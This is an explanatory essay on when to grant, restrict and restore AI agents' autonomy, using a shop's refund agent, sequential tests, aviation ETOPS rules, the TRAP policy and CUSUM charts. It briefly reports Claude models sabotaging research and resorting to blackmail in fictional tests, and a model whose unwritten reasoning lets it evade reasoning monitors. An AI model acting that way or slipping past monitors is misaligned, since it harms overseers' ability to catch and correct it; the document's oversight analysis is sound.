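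Suppose the shop would promote an agent with a 0.5% error rate but not one with a 2% rate. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good agent and a 5% risk of promoting the bad one. After each checked refund, it updates a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the agent is good, divided by their probability if it is bad. The ratio starts at 1. The good agent gets a refund right 99.5% of the time and the bad one 98%, so each correct refund multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153. An error is four times as likely from the bad agent, so each error divides the ratio by 4. The shop promotes the agent if the ratio reaches 19, which is 95% divided by 5%, and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

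It takes 194 correct refunds in a row to reach 19:

ln 19 / ln 1.0153 ≈ 194

Each error raises the number of correct refunds an agent needs by about 91, because ln 4 / ln 1.0153 ≈ 91. An agent with one error therefore needs about 285 correct refunds in total, and an agent with three errors in its first 80 refunds is rejected.

At 100 checks a week, the test would take a little over three weeks on average for an agent with a 0.5% error rate. A fixed sample with the same two risks would need about 525 refunds, or more than five weeks. *AgentAssay* cites Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem that no other test with the same risks needs fewer trials on average at the two chosen error rates. An agent with a 1% error rate, which is between those two, could pass or fail.

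Telling low error rates apart takes many trials because even the worse agent seldom makes a mistake. In *AgentAssay*'s example, the tester wants to know whether an agent succeeds 90% of the time or only 80%, and by the paper's formula 20 successes in a row are enough.

### Testing until the agent passes

Suppose the shop uses a simpler rule and promotes the agent if it handles 150 checked refunds in a row correctly. An agent with a 2% error rate has only a 5% chance of passing. But the head of customer service wants the savings, so each time the agent fails, she tests it again on the next 150 refunds. She can run 34 such tests in a year, which gives the agent about an 81% chance of passing at least one. If she instead watches the record continuously and promotes the agent after any run of 150 correct refunds, it will qualify in less than ten weeks on average.

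This can happen even if she is honest. Each test has a 5% risk, but she stops only when she gets the answer she wants. Companies that compare two versions of a web page make the same mistake when they keep checking the results and stop once one version seems better. Statisticians call this *peeking*. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential tests to the software that checks agents' work, cites research on it.

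Some tests keep the risk at 5% however often anyone looks. To see how, treat the ratio from the sequential test as money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent is good. Each correct refund multiplies the money by 1.0153, and each error leaves the gambler with a quarter of it. If the agent's real error rate is 2%, these bets are exactly fair:

0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1

Someone who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. At error rates above 2%, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is even smaller. The shop can therefore check the total after every refund, for as long as it likes, and promote the agent if the total reaches $20. An agent that makes no errors reaches $20 after 198 refunds. Under the rule of 150 in a row, one lucky run could get a bad agent promoted despite its earlier errors, but under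 the betting method every earlier error still counts against it.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such methods let people monitor continuously and stop for any reason, but that nobody had yet used them to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence to govern an AI system. The statistics are well established, so to use them an organisation would mainly need a spreadsheet and the discipline not to start again at $1 after a bad month.

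Starting again is reasonable when the supplier releases a new version of the agent. But if every version gets its own 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the shop will eventually approve a bad one. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that analyse experiments and may propose their own updates. Its procedure freezes each proposed version and tests it on newly simulated data, which limits the chance of ever deploying a version with too many false positives, regardless of the number of updates proposed. The shop could get a similar guarantee by allowing a 2.5% risk for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, since these risks never add up to more than 5%. The first version would have to reach $40 and the second $80, and each doubling takes about 46 more clean refunds.

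### The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule

*The Digital Apprentice*, published in June 2026, is one of the few designs for agents that state exactly what earns a promotion. It places an agent in one of four tiers for each skill.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Authorises the next tier after an observation period |
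| L0, sandbox | Writes drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produces work intended for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Acts by itself under continuous monitoring | Handles exceptions |

Before an agent can move from L0 to L1 or from L1 to L2, people must have corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of outputs than of the batch three before it, and the latest share must be below a set limit. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs in the latest batch must also score well. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the system must record it.

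Suppose the shop uses batches of 100 refunds and a limit of 5%. An agent that needs 9, 7, 6 and 4 corrections in four successive batches meets the first two conditions, since 4 is less than 9 and below the limit. An agent that needs no corrections in any batch can never be promoted, because zero is not less than zero. An agent that starts badly and then becomes perfect has at most three batches in which to earn promotion before it becomes ineligible for the same reason.

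The same condition also lets some agents pass by luck. If clerks correct 2% of an agent's drafts on average and the agent never improves, its latest batch will have fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time. The shop could drop the requirement to improve for any agent already below the limit, and make the batches large enough to show that the error rate is as low as it wants. *The Digital Apprentice* does not specify a batch size, and a batch of 20 with no corrections gives an upper bound of about 15% on the error rate.

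An agent's perfect record may mean that the clerks checking its work have stopped reading it. Seeding the work with deliberate errors would show whether they have, unlike blocking the agent forever, and *The Digital Apprentice* recommends doing this periodically.

Its pilot tested the quality of the system's answers, not the promotion rule. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they gave a realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 when the model could only look up passages in a professional's material, and 0.957 after the system had converted that material into guidance on methods and style. The score fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and a change of technique brought it back to 0.957. The pilot reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, and no human ratings to compare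 with the model's. It offers some evidence that the system can measure and improve its answers, but no evidence that agents promoted under the rule go on to behave well.

### Airliners with two engines

Aviation regulators have tied permission to a measured failure rate since the 1980s. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it has to reach an airport on the other one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore limits how far these aircraft may fly from an airport, measured in minutes of flight on one engine. It calls flights beyond the basic limit *extended operations*, or ETOPS.

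The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limits to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were usable landing fields at least every 100 miles. A 60-minute limit followed in 1953 for aircraft with two or three engines, and three-engine aircraft became exempt in 1964. The table combines the later history from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) with the engine shutdown rates in the current rule, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

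| Distance from an airport | First allowed | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | None set at the time |
| Up to 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05, or one in 20,000 hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02, or one in 50,000 hours |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 2000, for up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific; more widely from 2007 | 0.01, or one in 100,000 hours |

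The FAA first permitted extended operations before it had a numerical reliability standard. According to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the agency began in 1985 by having manufacturers fix every problem that came up in service, and added the standard only at the end of 1988.

Under the normal route, a combination of aircraft type and engine must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in service worldwide. An airline must then fly that combination for 12 months before it can go up to 120 minutes from an airport, and for another 12 months at that level before it can go up to 180 minutes. These steps resemble the shop's, except that the worldwide fleet's record counts as well as the airline's own.

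Even 250,000 hours is a small sample for such low rates. By the rule of three, an engine with no shutdowns in that time could still have a true rate of 0.012 per 1,000 hours, which is above the strictest limit. The FAA compensates by examining causes. The manufacturer must list every shutdown and show that it has a remedy for each cause it can identify and fix, unless the rate is already low enough. The shop could also examine causes, because ten errors with one known and corrected cause are less worrying than three that nobody can explain.

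Small fleets have the same difficulty as small shops. An airline with ten two-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. One engine shutdown puts its shutdown rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest limit, and keeps it there for 12 months. The FAA therefore says it will not revoke an airline's approval because of a high rate alone, and first looks for a common cause or a fault in the airline's procedures.

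The FAA considers the scheme a success. Two-engine extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the agency had once thought possible. The FAA credits better designs and the maintenance programmes that manufacturers introduced to stay below the limit. Engines might have improved anyway, but airlines had a reason to want reliable ones.

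The FAA's risk model explains why engine reliability earned so much extra distance. It multiplies the length of the route (*L*) by the average distance to an airport (*D*) and the square of the engine failure rate (*E*):

Risk = *L* × *D* × *E*²

The risk depends on the square of the failure rate because both engines have to fail, so halving the failure rate allows four times the distance at the same risk. But this holds only if the engines fail independently, and the FAA considered shared causes and running out of fuel the biggest threats. One three-engine airliner nearly lost all its engines after mechanics installed the same part incorrectly on each. Airlines must therefore try to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit, and take extra precautions when they can't.

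The shop would make the same mistake if it multiplied the error rates of its agent and an AI monitor. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and the monitor independently misses 10% of those errors, 0.2% of refunds go wrong unnoticed. But if both rely on the same outdated returns policy, the monitor could miss all of the agent's errors, and the full 2% would go unnoticed.

The FAA later came to rely less on time in service. In 1994, it set conditions under which the Boeing 777 could fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, according to the Federal Register (2003). Boeing had to make up for the missing service record with extensive tests and show that its design eliminated the faults of earlier aircraft. Airlines also gained a faster route to approval, and the FAA says most later approvals did not require them to build up experience with the particular aircraft and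 engine first. This worked because engineers had learned from decades of engine shutdowns what made engines fail. People who run AI agents seldom understand the causes of failure that well, so they have less reason to grant autonomy before an agent has built up a track record.

### Where a track record is not enough

Some failures are too rare for a track record to rule out. The shop would need 3 million clean emails to justify letting its agent send messages that could expose all its customer records. At 1,000 emails a week, that would take 58 years.

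RAND researchers found the same problem with self-driving cars in 2016. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their estimate, which matches the rule of three, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles by RAND's figures, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. A company can therefore compare its cars with human drivers on injuries much sooner than on deaths.

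Aviation's safety targets are far too strict for any such test to confirm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to show. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software. They also doubted that running several separately written programs would solve the problem, since the programs may not fail independently.

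Ordinary refunds aren't independent either. If the agent misreads a new returns policy, it will make the same mistake on every refund the policy affects. For the same reason, 1,000 correct refunds under a policy it read correctly may be little more evidence than one. A clean record from July also doesn't include the Christmas presents that customers return in January. The rule of three assumes each refund is an independent trial, so it makes such a record look stronger than it is.

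Easy cases add to the count in the same way. Suppose 25 of the agent's 250 clean refunds were hard ones. The bound is 1.2% overall but about 12% for hard refunds, because the other 225 provide almost no evidence about them. If the agent has never handled a refund above $50, its record on small ones sets no bound for larger ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that people make a similar error with self-driving cars when they compare crash rates in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones.

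Deliberate tests can supply some of the missing evidence. If the agent rejects 300 forged receipts in a row, it probably accepts no more than 1% of such forgeries. If one request in 1,000 involves a forgery, forgeries should then cause at most one wrong refund in 100,000. The shop would have to check 300,000 live refunds to show that without tests, which would mean checking every refund for almost six years. The estimate from tests holds only if the test forgeries resemble those that real fraudsters use.

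For dangers that nobody can test well, the shop can limit the agent's autonomy, for example by requiring a clerk to approve any email with customer records attached. The agent could also have a safe mode, as many safety-critical systems do, and return to drafting whenever a case looks unfamiliar. The safe mode helps only if the agent or its monitor can recognise such cases.

The other option is to reduce the cost of each failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping failures detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. Suppose the payment system holds each $2,000 refund for two days while software checks it against the warehouse's records, catching 95% of mistakes before the money leaves. The average cost of an error falls from $2,000 to $100, and the shop needs 100 clean refunds instead of 2,000. At five refunds a week, the agent could qualify for that permission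 in 20 weeks.

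## When to reduce the agent's autonomy

Most designs for conditional autonomy let an agent lose autonomy faster than it can gain it. In *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an agent must spend at least two weeks observing, four weeks recommending actions for approval and eight weeks acting and then notifying people before it can reach the top level. Its technical and business owners must approve every promotion. At the top level, a single significant incident demotes it automatically. *The Digital Apprentice* also requires a person to authorise each promotion, but it demotes an agent automatically once corrections pass a limit or the work looks too unlike anything the agent has handled.

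*AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, lowers trust faster than it restores it. It keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly cuts the score by 30%. An agent that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one anomaly and needs 79 normal outcomes to recover. If it instead has three anomalies in a row, it loses permission to change data after the second and all its permissions after the third. These settings are a matter of choice, and across 23 configurations, agents lost all permissions after one to ten anomalies.

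Microsoft automatically demotes agents in production. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in the company's cloud network. An agent that fails too often on one category of incident loses autonomy for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to suggesting repairs for engineers to carry out. Malik reports that agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without human help, but doesn't report how often agents were demoted, so the results can't show whether the failure limits were well chosen.

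One reason to treat promotion and demotion differently is that an error is stronger evidence than a correct refund. In the earlier test to distinguish an agent with a 0.5% error rate from one with a 2% rate, a single error cancelled out about 91 correct refunds. The costs also differ. The shop pays clerks for a while if it demotes a good agent, but losses from a bad agent continue until someone steps in. Automatic demotion also doesn't depend on the head of customer service, who may be asleep or reluctant to lose the savings.

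### What false alarms cost

Having clerks approve every refund takes 100 hours of their time a week, which costs $3,000. If the agent's error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the shop pays about 15 more wrong refunds a week, worth $750 at an average of $50. One false alarm that lasts a week costs as much as noticing a real rise of that size four weeks late. On these figures, even a justified demotion costs more each week than it saves, so it makes sense only while someone is finding out whether errors will rise above 2%. The shop could also demote the agent for larger refunds alone, which would cost $900 a week.

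Demoting an agent also requires a fallback that can handle its work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that switching off a faulty AI judge may remove a safeguard, and advises hospitals to verify the fallback first. The shop may have cut its clerks' hours when it promoted the agent. If two clerks have to rush through all 1,000 refunds, they may miss many of the errors that the demotion was supposed to stop, as in Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires.

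People who get too many false alarms stop responding to them. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026) reviewed 13 studies. One reported 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false, and 93% of its nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review accepted studies of any quality, and the 93% figure relies on nurses' accounts of their own workplaces. But the review also describes patients who died after staff had turned alarms off.

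Operators may also keep an alarm but disable the automatic response it triggers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, its chief electronics technician testified that a fire and gas alarm system had been "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* disputes that motive, explaining that inhibited alarms still sounded for the people on watch and only the automatic responses were turned off. The shop would do much the same if it got tired of false demotions and changed the rule so that two wrong refunds only sent the head of customer service an email.

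Users of coding agents have already done something similar with permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

An automatic monitor can produce far more false alarms than its designers intended. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that check other models' work. When the checkers also received a detailed account of how the work was done, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct work they wrongly objected to rose from 39% to 60%. With equal amounts of correct and flawed work, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 2% of the work is flawed, as with the shop's refunds, a miss would have to do about 735 times as much harm. One low-effort remedy, labeling each piece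 of evidence with the option it described, cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, give one of the few complete specifications of a rule that moves an agent both up and down. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, starts with a readiness score:

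*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

Here *T* is trust, *S* is the stability of the agent's operation and *R* is the risk of its current situation, each between 0 and 1. The score supports one of six levels. A score below 0.20 is level 0, and levels 1 to 5 begin at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. For example, an agent with trust of 0.9, stability of 0.9 and risk of 0.1 scores 0.70, which supports level 4. Shihab and colleagues let the user decide what an agent may do at each level.

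At regular intervals, the policy recalculates the score and applies these rules in order:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level the new score supports, unless it is already lower.
2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the start of the next level, the observation counts towards promotion. Three in a row raise the agent by one level.
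3. Otherwise, the agent keeps its level and the count returns to zero.

An agent at level 3 therefore needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.70 to reach level 4. The extra 0.05 keeps an agent whose score hovers around 0.65 from being promoted on small fluctuations. It also puts level 5 out of reach, because promotion to level 5 requires a score of 0.85 and the highest possible score, with perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk, is 0.80.

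Shihab and colleagues compared the TRAP policy with a symmetric rule, which needs three observations in a row to move an agent in either direction. They used 100 synthetic histories of 100 intervals each. In each history, conditions worsened suddenly at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. TRAP cut the agent's autonomy level in the same interval as the decline in all 100 histories, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. During the 20 bad intervals, TRAP left the agent above the level its score supported for an average of 0.8 intervals, compared with 9.8 for the symmetric rule.

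TRAP also began promoting agents again sooner than the symmetric rule, after 10.7 intervals of recovery instead of 17.1. The entire difference came from about a third of the histories, probably because TRAP had demoted those agents further and lower levels require a lower score for promotion. The drawback was that 56% of TRAP's promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% under the symmetric rule.

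### Slow decline

TRAP demotes an agent only when its readiness score falls by more than 0.10 in a single step. An agent whose score falls from 0.70 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05 therefore never loses a level.

| Interval | Score | Level the score supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
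| 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If the score then stays at 0.40, the symmetric rule moves the agent to level 2 at interval 8, while TRAP leaves it at level 4 indefinitely. If the score had fallen that far in one interval, TRAP would have moved the agent to level 2 immediately.

Shihab and colleagues measured this weakness by spreading the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. TRAP demoted the agent in only four of the 100 histories with the 5-interval decline, and in none with the longer declines. On average, agents had too much autonomy for 18.9, 18.2 and 15.9 of the 20 intervals, respectively, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. For the two longer declines, TRAP did slightly worse than a policy that never changes an agent's level, because it had promoted a few agents before the decline began.

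The simulation used no real agent, and its measure of excess autonomy depends on the same score that drives the policy, so it can't show how much harm the delay would do. But the failure follows from the rule itself, and any rule that reacts only to sudden changes will fail the same way. A refund agent's performance could decline slowly, for example, if fraudsters shared a trick that works on it and a few more used it each week.

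Shihab and colleagues suggest fixing this with a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they did not test it. For example, the policy could demote any agent whose score has supported a lower level for three intervals in a row. In the table, that would happen at interval 4.

Factories have long had a tool for slow decline, the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. The chart keeps a running total of how far results are worse than normal:

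*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *k*)

Here *x*ₙ is the latest measurement of how badly the agent is performing, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Good results reduce the total, but never below zero, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a set limit. For the slide from 0.70 to 0.40, *x*ₙ could be the score's shortfall from 0.70. With an allowance of 0.025 and a limit of 0.20, the alarm would sound at interval 3, when the score was still 0.55.

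*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the CUSUM with an older chart that judges each measurement separately. When the average shifts by half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes 38 measurements to detect the change, while the older chart takes 155. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, about one in 465 measurements instead of one in 370. It is slightly slower to detect very large shifts, so factories often run both charts, much as Shihab and colleagues would combine two triggers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends the CUSUM for detecting subtle, gradual changes in medical AI.

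### How much to check

Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises from its usual 0.5%, or about 5 wrong refunds a week, to 2%, or about 20. The table shows how well the shop could detect the rise if its reviewer noticed every error. The percentages differ slightly from the earlier ones, which were for exactly 5 or 20 errors, because the number of errors varies by chance from week to week.

| Refunds checked | Demote after | Rise caught in a given week | False alarm in a given week | Reviewer's hours |
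|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 errors | 60% | 9% | 10 |
| 100 | 3 errors | 32% | 1.4% | 10 |
| 300 | 5 errors | 72% | 1.8% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 12 errors | 98% | 0.5% | 100 |

When the shop checks everything, it nearly always catches the rise within a week and has a false alarm about once in three and a half years. To make false alarms that rare with a 10% sample, it would have to find three or four errors in one week before raising an alarm. The rise would then go unnoticed for three to seven weeks on average. Lighter checking, the usual reward for good conduct, therefore makes it slower to discover when conduct gets worse.

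Keeping a running total of errors gives fewer false alarms than judging each week separately, using the same sample. Each week, the shop could add the number of errors found and subtract one, never letting the total fall below zero, and demote the agent if the total reaches 3. With 100 refunds checked a week, this would catch the rise in about three and a half weeks on average and give a false alarm about once in 178 weeks. Demoting the agent after three errors in a single week is slightly faster, at just over three weeks, but gives a false alarm about once in 71 weeks.

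Factories also found a way to lighten checks after good work and tighten them again quickly. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan, introduced by H. F. Dodge, in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking everything. Suppose the shop requires 100 correct refunds in a row and then samples 10%. It would check about 16% of refunds from an agent with a 0.5% error rate, and about 46% from one with a 2% rate. Because worse agents get more checking, no more than about 1.1% of refunds stay wrong in the long run, whatever the agent's error rate, as long as that rate is steady and the shop corrects every error it finds.

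However, the error rate may not be steady. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the average share of defects in that case, but the limit is different and, with the shop's numbers, could be much higher. An agent that was always right under full checking and always wrong under sampling would get 100 refunds right in a row, then pay an average of nine wrong ones before the reviewer sampled one, so about 8% of its refunds would be wrong.

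### Restoring autonomy

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), possible causes include changes in the model, its tools, or the users' requests. The measurement may also have changed, for example if the shop has hired a stricter reviewer. *The Digital Apprentice* prescribes a different response for each kind of cause. If the agent has got worse, the operator restores an earlier version and reviews its work more often. If the experts have changed how they work, the agent needs new examples. If the definition of good work has changed, the operator rescores the old record by the new standard.

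*The Digital Apprentice* requires a demoted agent to pass the whole promotion test again and get new authorisation from a person. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants someone to find the cause of any incident and verify the fix before an agent is promoted to either of the Alliance's top two levels. For an agent with a fixed model, finding the cause and verifying the fix matter more than a long wait.

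At the drafting level, clerks check every refund, so the shop can quickly collect the evidence it needs to restore the permission. An agent that makes no errors passes the betting test described earlier after 198 checked refunds, which takes about two weeks at 100 checks a week but less than two days when clerks check everything. However, if the fault affects only late returns, those 198 refunds may include just a couple of them, so the shop should also test the repaired agent on invented late returns. If a second reviewer finds that the alarm was false, for example because both "errors" were correct refunds, the shop can restore the permission the same day without a new test.

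The fix may not have worked, so the shop should watch the agent more closely just after restoring a permission. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a method called a head start, which starts the running total at half the alarm limit instead of zero. In its example, this cut the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, with only slightly more frequent false alarms. If the shop started its total at 2 after a restoration, with an alarm at 3, it would catch an agent still making 2% errors in about two weeks instead of three and a half.

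AI agents also tend to be slow to regain trust in one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much less an agent checked a teammate with a good record. The more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Their trust returned more slowly after a failure than it had first formed, and failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread out. The shop has reason to react the same way, since three errors in a week are more likely to share a cause than three in six months.

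### Different levels in the same condition

Under rules like TRAP, an agent's autonomy level depends on its history as well as its current condition. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, two agents have the same trust (0.68), stability (0.76) and risk (0.16), and therefore the same score (0.536), but one is at level 0 and the other is at level 3. They found a three-level gap in all 50 conditions they tested, which covered a narrow range of scores.

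A gap that large would not last if both scores stayed at 0.536. Under the published rule, reaching level 1 requires a score of 0.25 and reaching level 2 requires 0.40, so the lower agent would reach level 2 within six intervals. It would stop there because reaching level 3 requires 0.55, while the other agent would keep level 3. An agent whose score had fallen slowly from a higher value could keep level 4. Two agents with identical scores could therefore stay two levels apart as long as their condition doesn't change.

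Some difference between agents' levels is reasonable. An agent that has just recovered from a serious fault deserves more caution than one with a long clean record, even if both did equally well this week. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also explicitly allows two grantors to apply different policies to the same evidence. But the difference between level 2 and level 4 in the example may reflect only how fast each score changed. Anyone who saw only the levels would conclude that the agent at level 4 was safer.

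The shop can guard against this by recording the reason and date for each level change. Larsen and Moghaddam would store each agent's levels in a version-controlled file that AI agents can't edit, so that every change leaves a record. The three-month expiry dates discussed earlier also help, because they limit how long an agent can keep a level that its recent results no longer support.

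## Changes that invalidate the record, and actions already approved

A change to an agent can remove the basis for its autonomy even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the shop's reviewer has rechecked 2,000 of the refund agent's refunds and found an error rate of 0.5%. On Monday, the supplier replaces the model inside the agent. The agent keeps its name, login and $500 limit, but that limit was based on the old model's record.

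A track record applies to the *configuration* that produced it, meaning the combination of model, instructions, tools, memory and surroundings. Even a small detail of the instructions can affect behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario. The model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

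The shop should log the versions of the model, instructions and tools with every refund, so that it can tell later which refunds count towards the current agent's record. Memory is harder to handle, because the configuration of an agent that takes notes on its cases changes slightly every day. The shop could hold new notes back and add them once a month, after testing the agent with them.

### Valid evidence that no longer applies

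*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a November 2026 proposal by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, lets evidence support a permission only if it is both valid and applicable. Evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and has not expired. It is *applicable* if the agent's current configuration and surroundings meet the conditions on which the evidence depends. For example, a test of version 17 of an agent's software is still a true record of that version after version 18 replaces it, but it may no longer be a reason to trust the agent. In that case, the grantor doesn't yet know whether version 18 is safe.

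To use this distinction, a grantor has to record the conditions along with the evidence. In Shajari's main example, a trading agent earned its autonomy while prices were fairly stable and buyers were easy to find. If the market becomes turbulent, its permission shrinks, even though nobody has changed the agent.

Shajari tried this in a simulated trading system. When the market entered an unfamiliar state, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade with real money. The agent regained both when the market returned to normal. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence left another agent with a $5,000 limit and permission to trade with real money, so the applicability of the evidence alone doesn't determine the level of autonomy. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect because no evidence depended on it.

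Shajari wrote the conditions and fed each change directly to the software, so the experiment shows that the rules worked as written, but not whether a grantor would think of the right conditions or notice a change in time. For example, if nobody at the shop writes down that the agent's record comes from ordinary weeks, a holiday surge won't trigger anything.

### Three changes to the refund agent

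The table shows which evidence would survive three changes at the shop, and a reasonable level for the agent until new evidence arrives.

| Change | Still applies | No longer applies | Level in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the payment system's limits | The agent's error rates | Drafting, while the old version keeps working if the supplier allows it |
| New payment tool | The record of judging which refunds the shop owes | Tests of the limits; the record of paying the right amount once | Paying up to $50 and drafting the rest |
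| Holiday surge with unfamiliar fraud | The record on ordinary returns; tests of the limits | The record on claims where the customer sends nothing back | Paying up to $500 once the warehouse has the goods, and drafting other claims |

The payment system refuses a $600 refund whichever model requests it, so tests of that limit remain valid when the model changes. The reviewer's miss rate may change, however, because the new model could make subtler mistakes. The miss rate of automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning may change too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that caught 90% of the old model's violations might therefore catch a smaller share of the new model's.

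A new payment tool may cause payment errors even though the agent's judgment is the same. The tool might expect amounts in cents, or pay twice when the agent repeats a request after a delay. The shop can test for these faults quickly because software can compare every payment with the amount the agent decided on. After a week of 700 small refunds without a mismatch, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 0.4%, and the shop can restore the $500 limit.

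That reasoning holds only if the new tool does the same job as the old one. If the new tool can also send money to any bank account, the agent can now take a kind of action it has no record of taking. Kutasov and colleagues found that good conduct in conversation didn't guarantee good conduct with tools. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all its training data for safe behaviour was chats without tools. That was enough for chat, but the models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they could act.

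The agent and its tools stay the same during the holiday surge, but suppose requests triple to 3,000 a week and fraudsters start sending fake photographs of parcels that supposedly arrived empty. Returning the agent to drafting for every request would take clerks 300 hours a week, which the shop is unlikely to have in December. Checking only the empty-parcel claims would take 15 hours if 150 customers a week made them. The shop could decide in advance to start these checks whenever such claims exceed 3% of requests.

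In Shajari's simulation, the agent regained its permission as soon as the market calmed. The shop shouldn't restore its agent's permission that quickly in January, because fraudsters will still know the trick. Clerks should keep handling empty-parcel claims until the agent has rejected enough invented ones.

### What to do after an update

The simplest response to a new model version is a full reset, in which the agent goes back to drafting and earns each permission again. This is easy to explain and doesn't require guessing how similar the versions are. In the betting test described earlier, a version that makes no errors needs 198 checked refunds. If the shop wants that many for small refunds and again for larger ones, the 396 checks cost about $1,200 at $3 each. The shop could afford that twice a year, but if the supplier updated the model every week, the agent would spend about two-thirds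 of its time drafting larger refunds, and the shop might start refusing updates it needs.

Alternatively, Shajari would let a grantor keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, as with the new payment tool. A grantor could also keep all the permissions if the original evidence explicitly covered this type of update, much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

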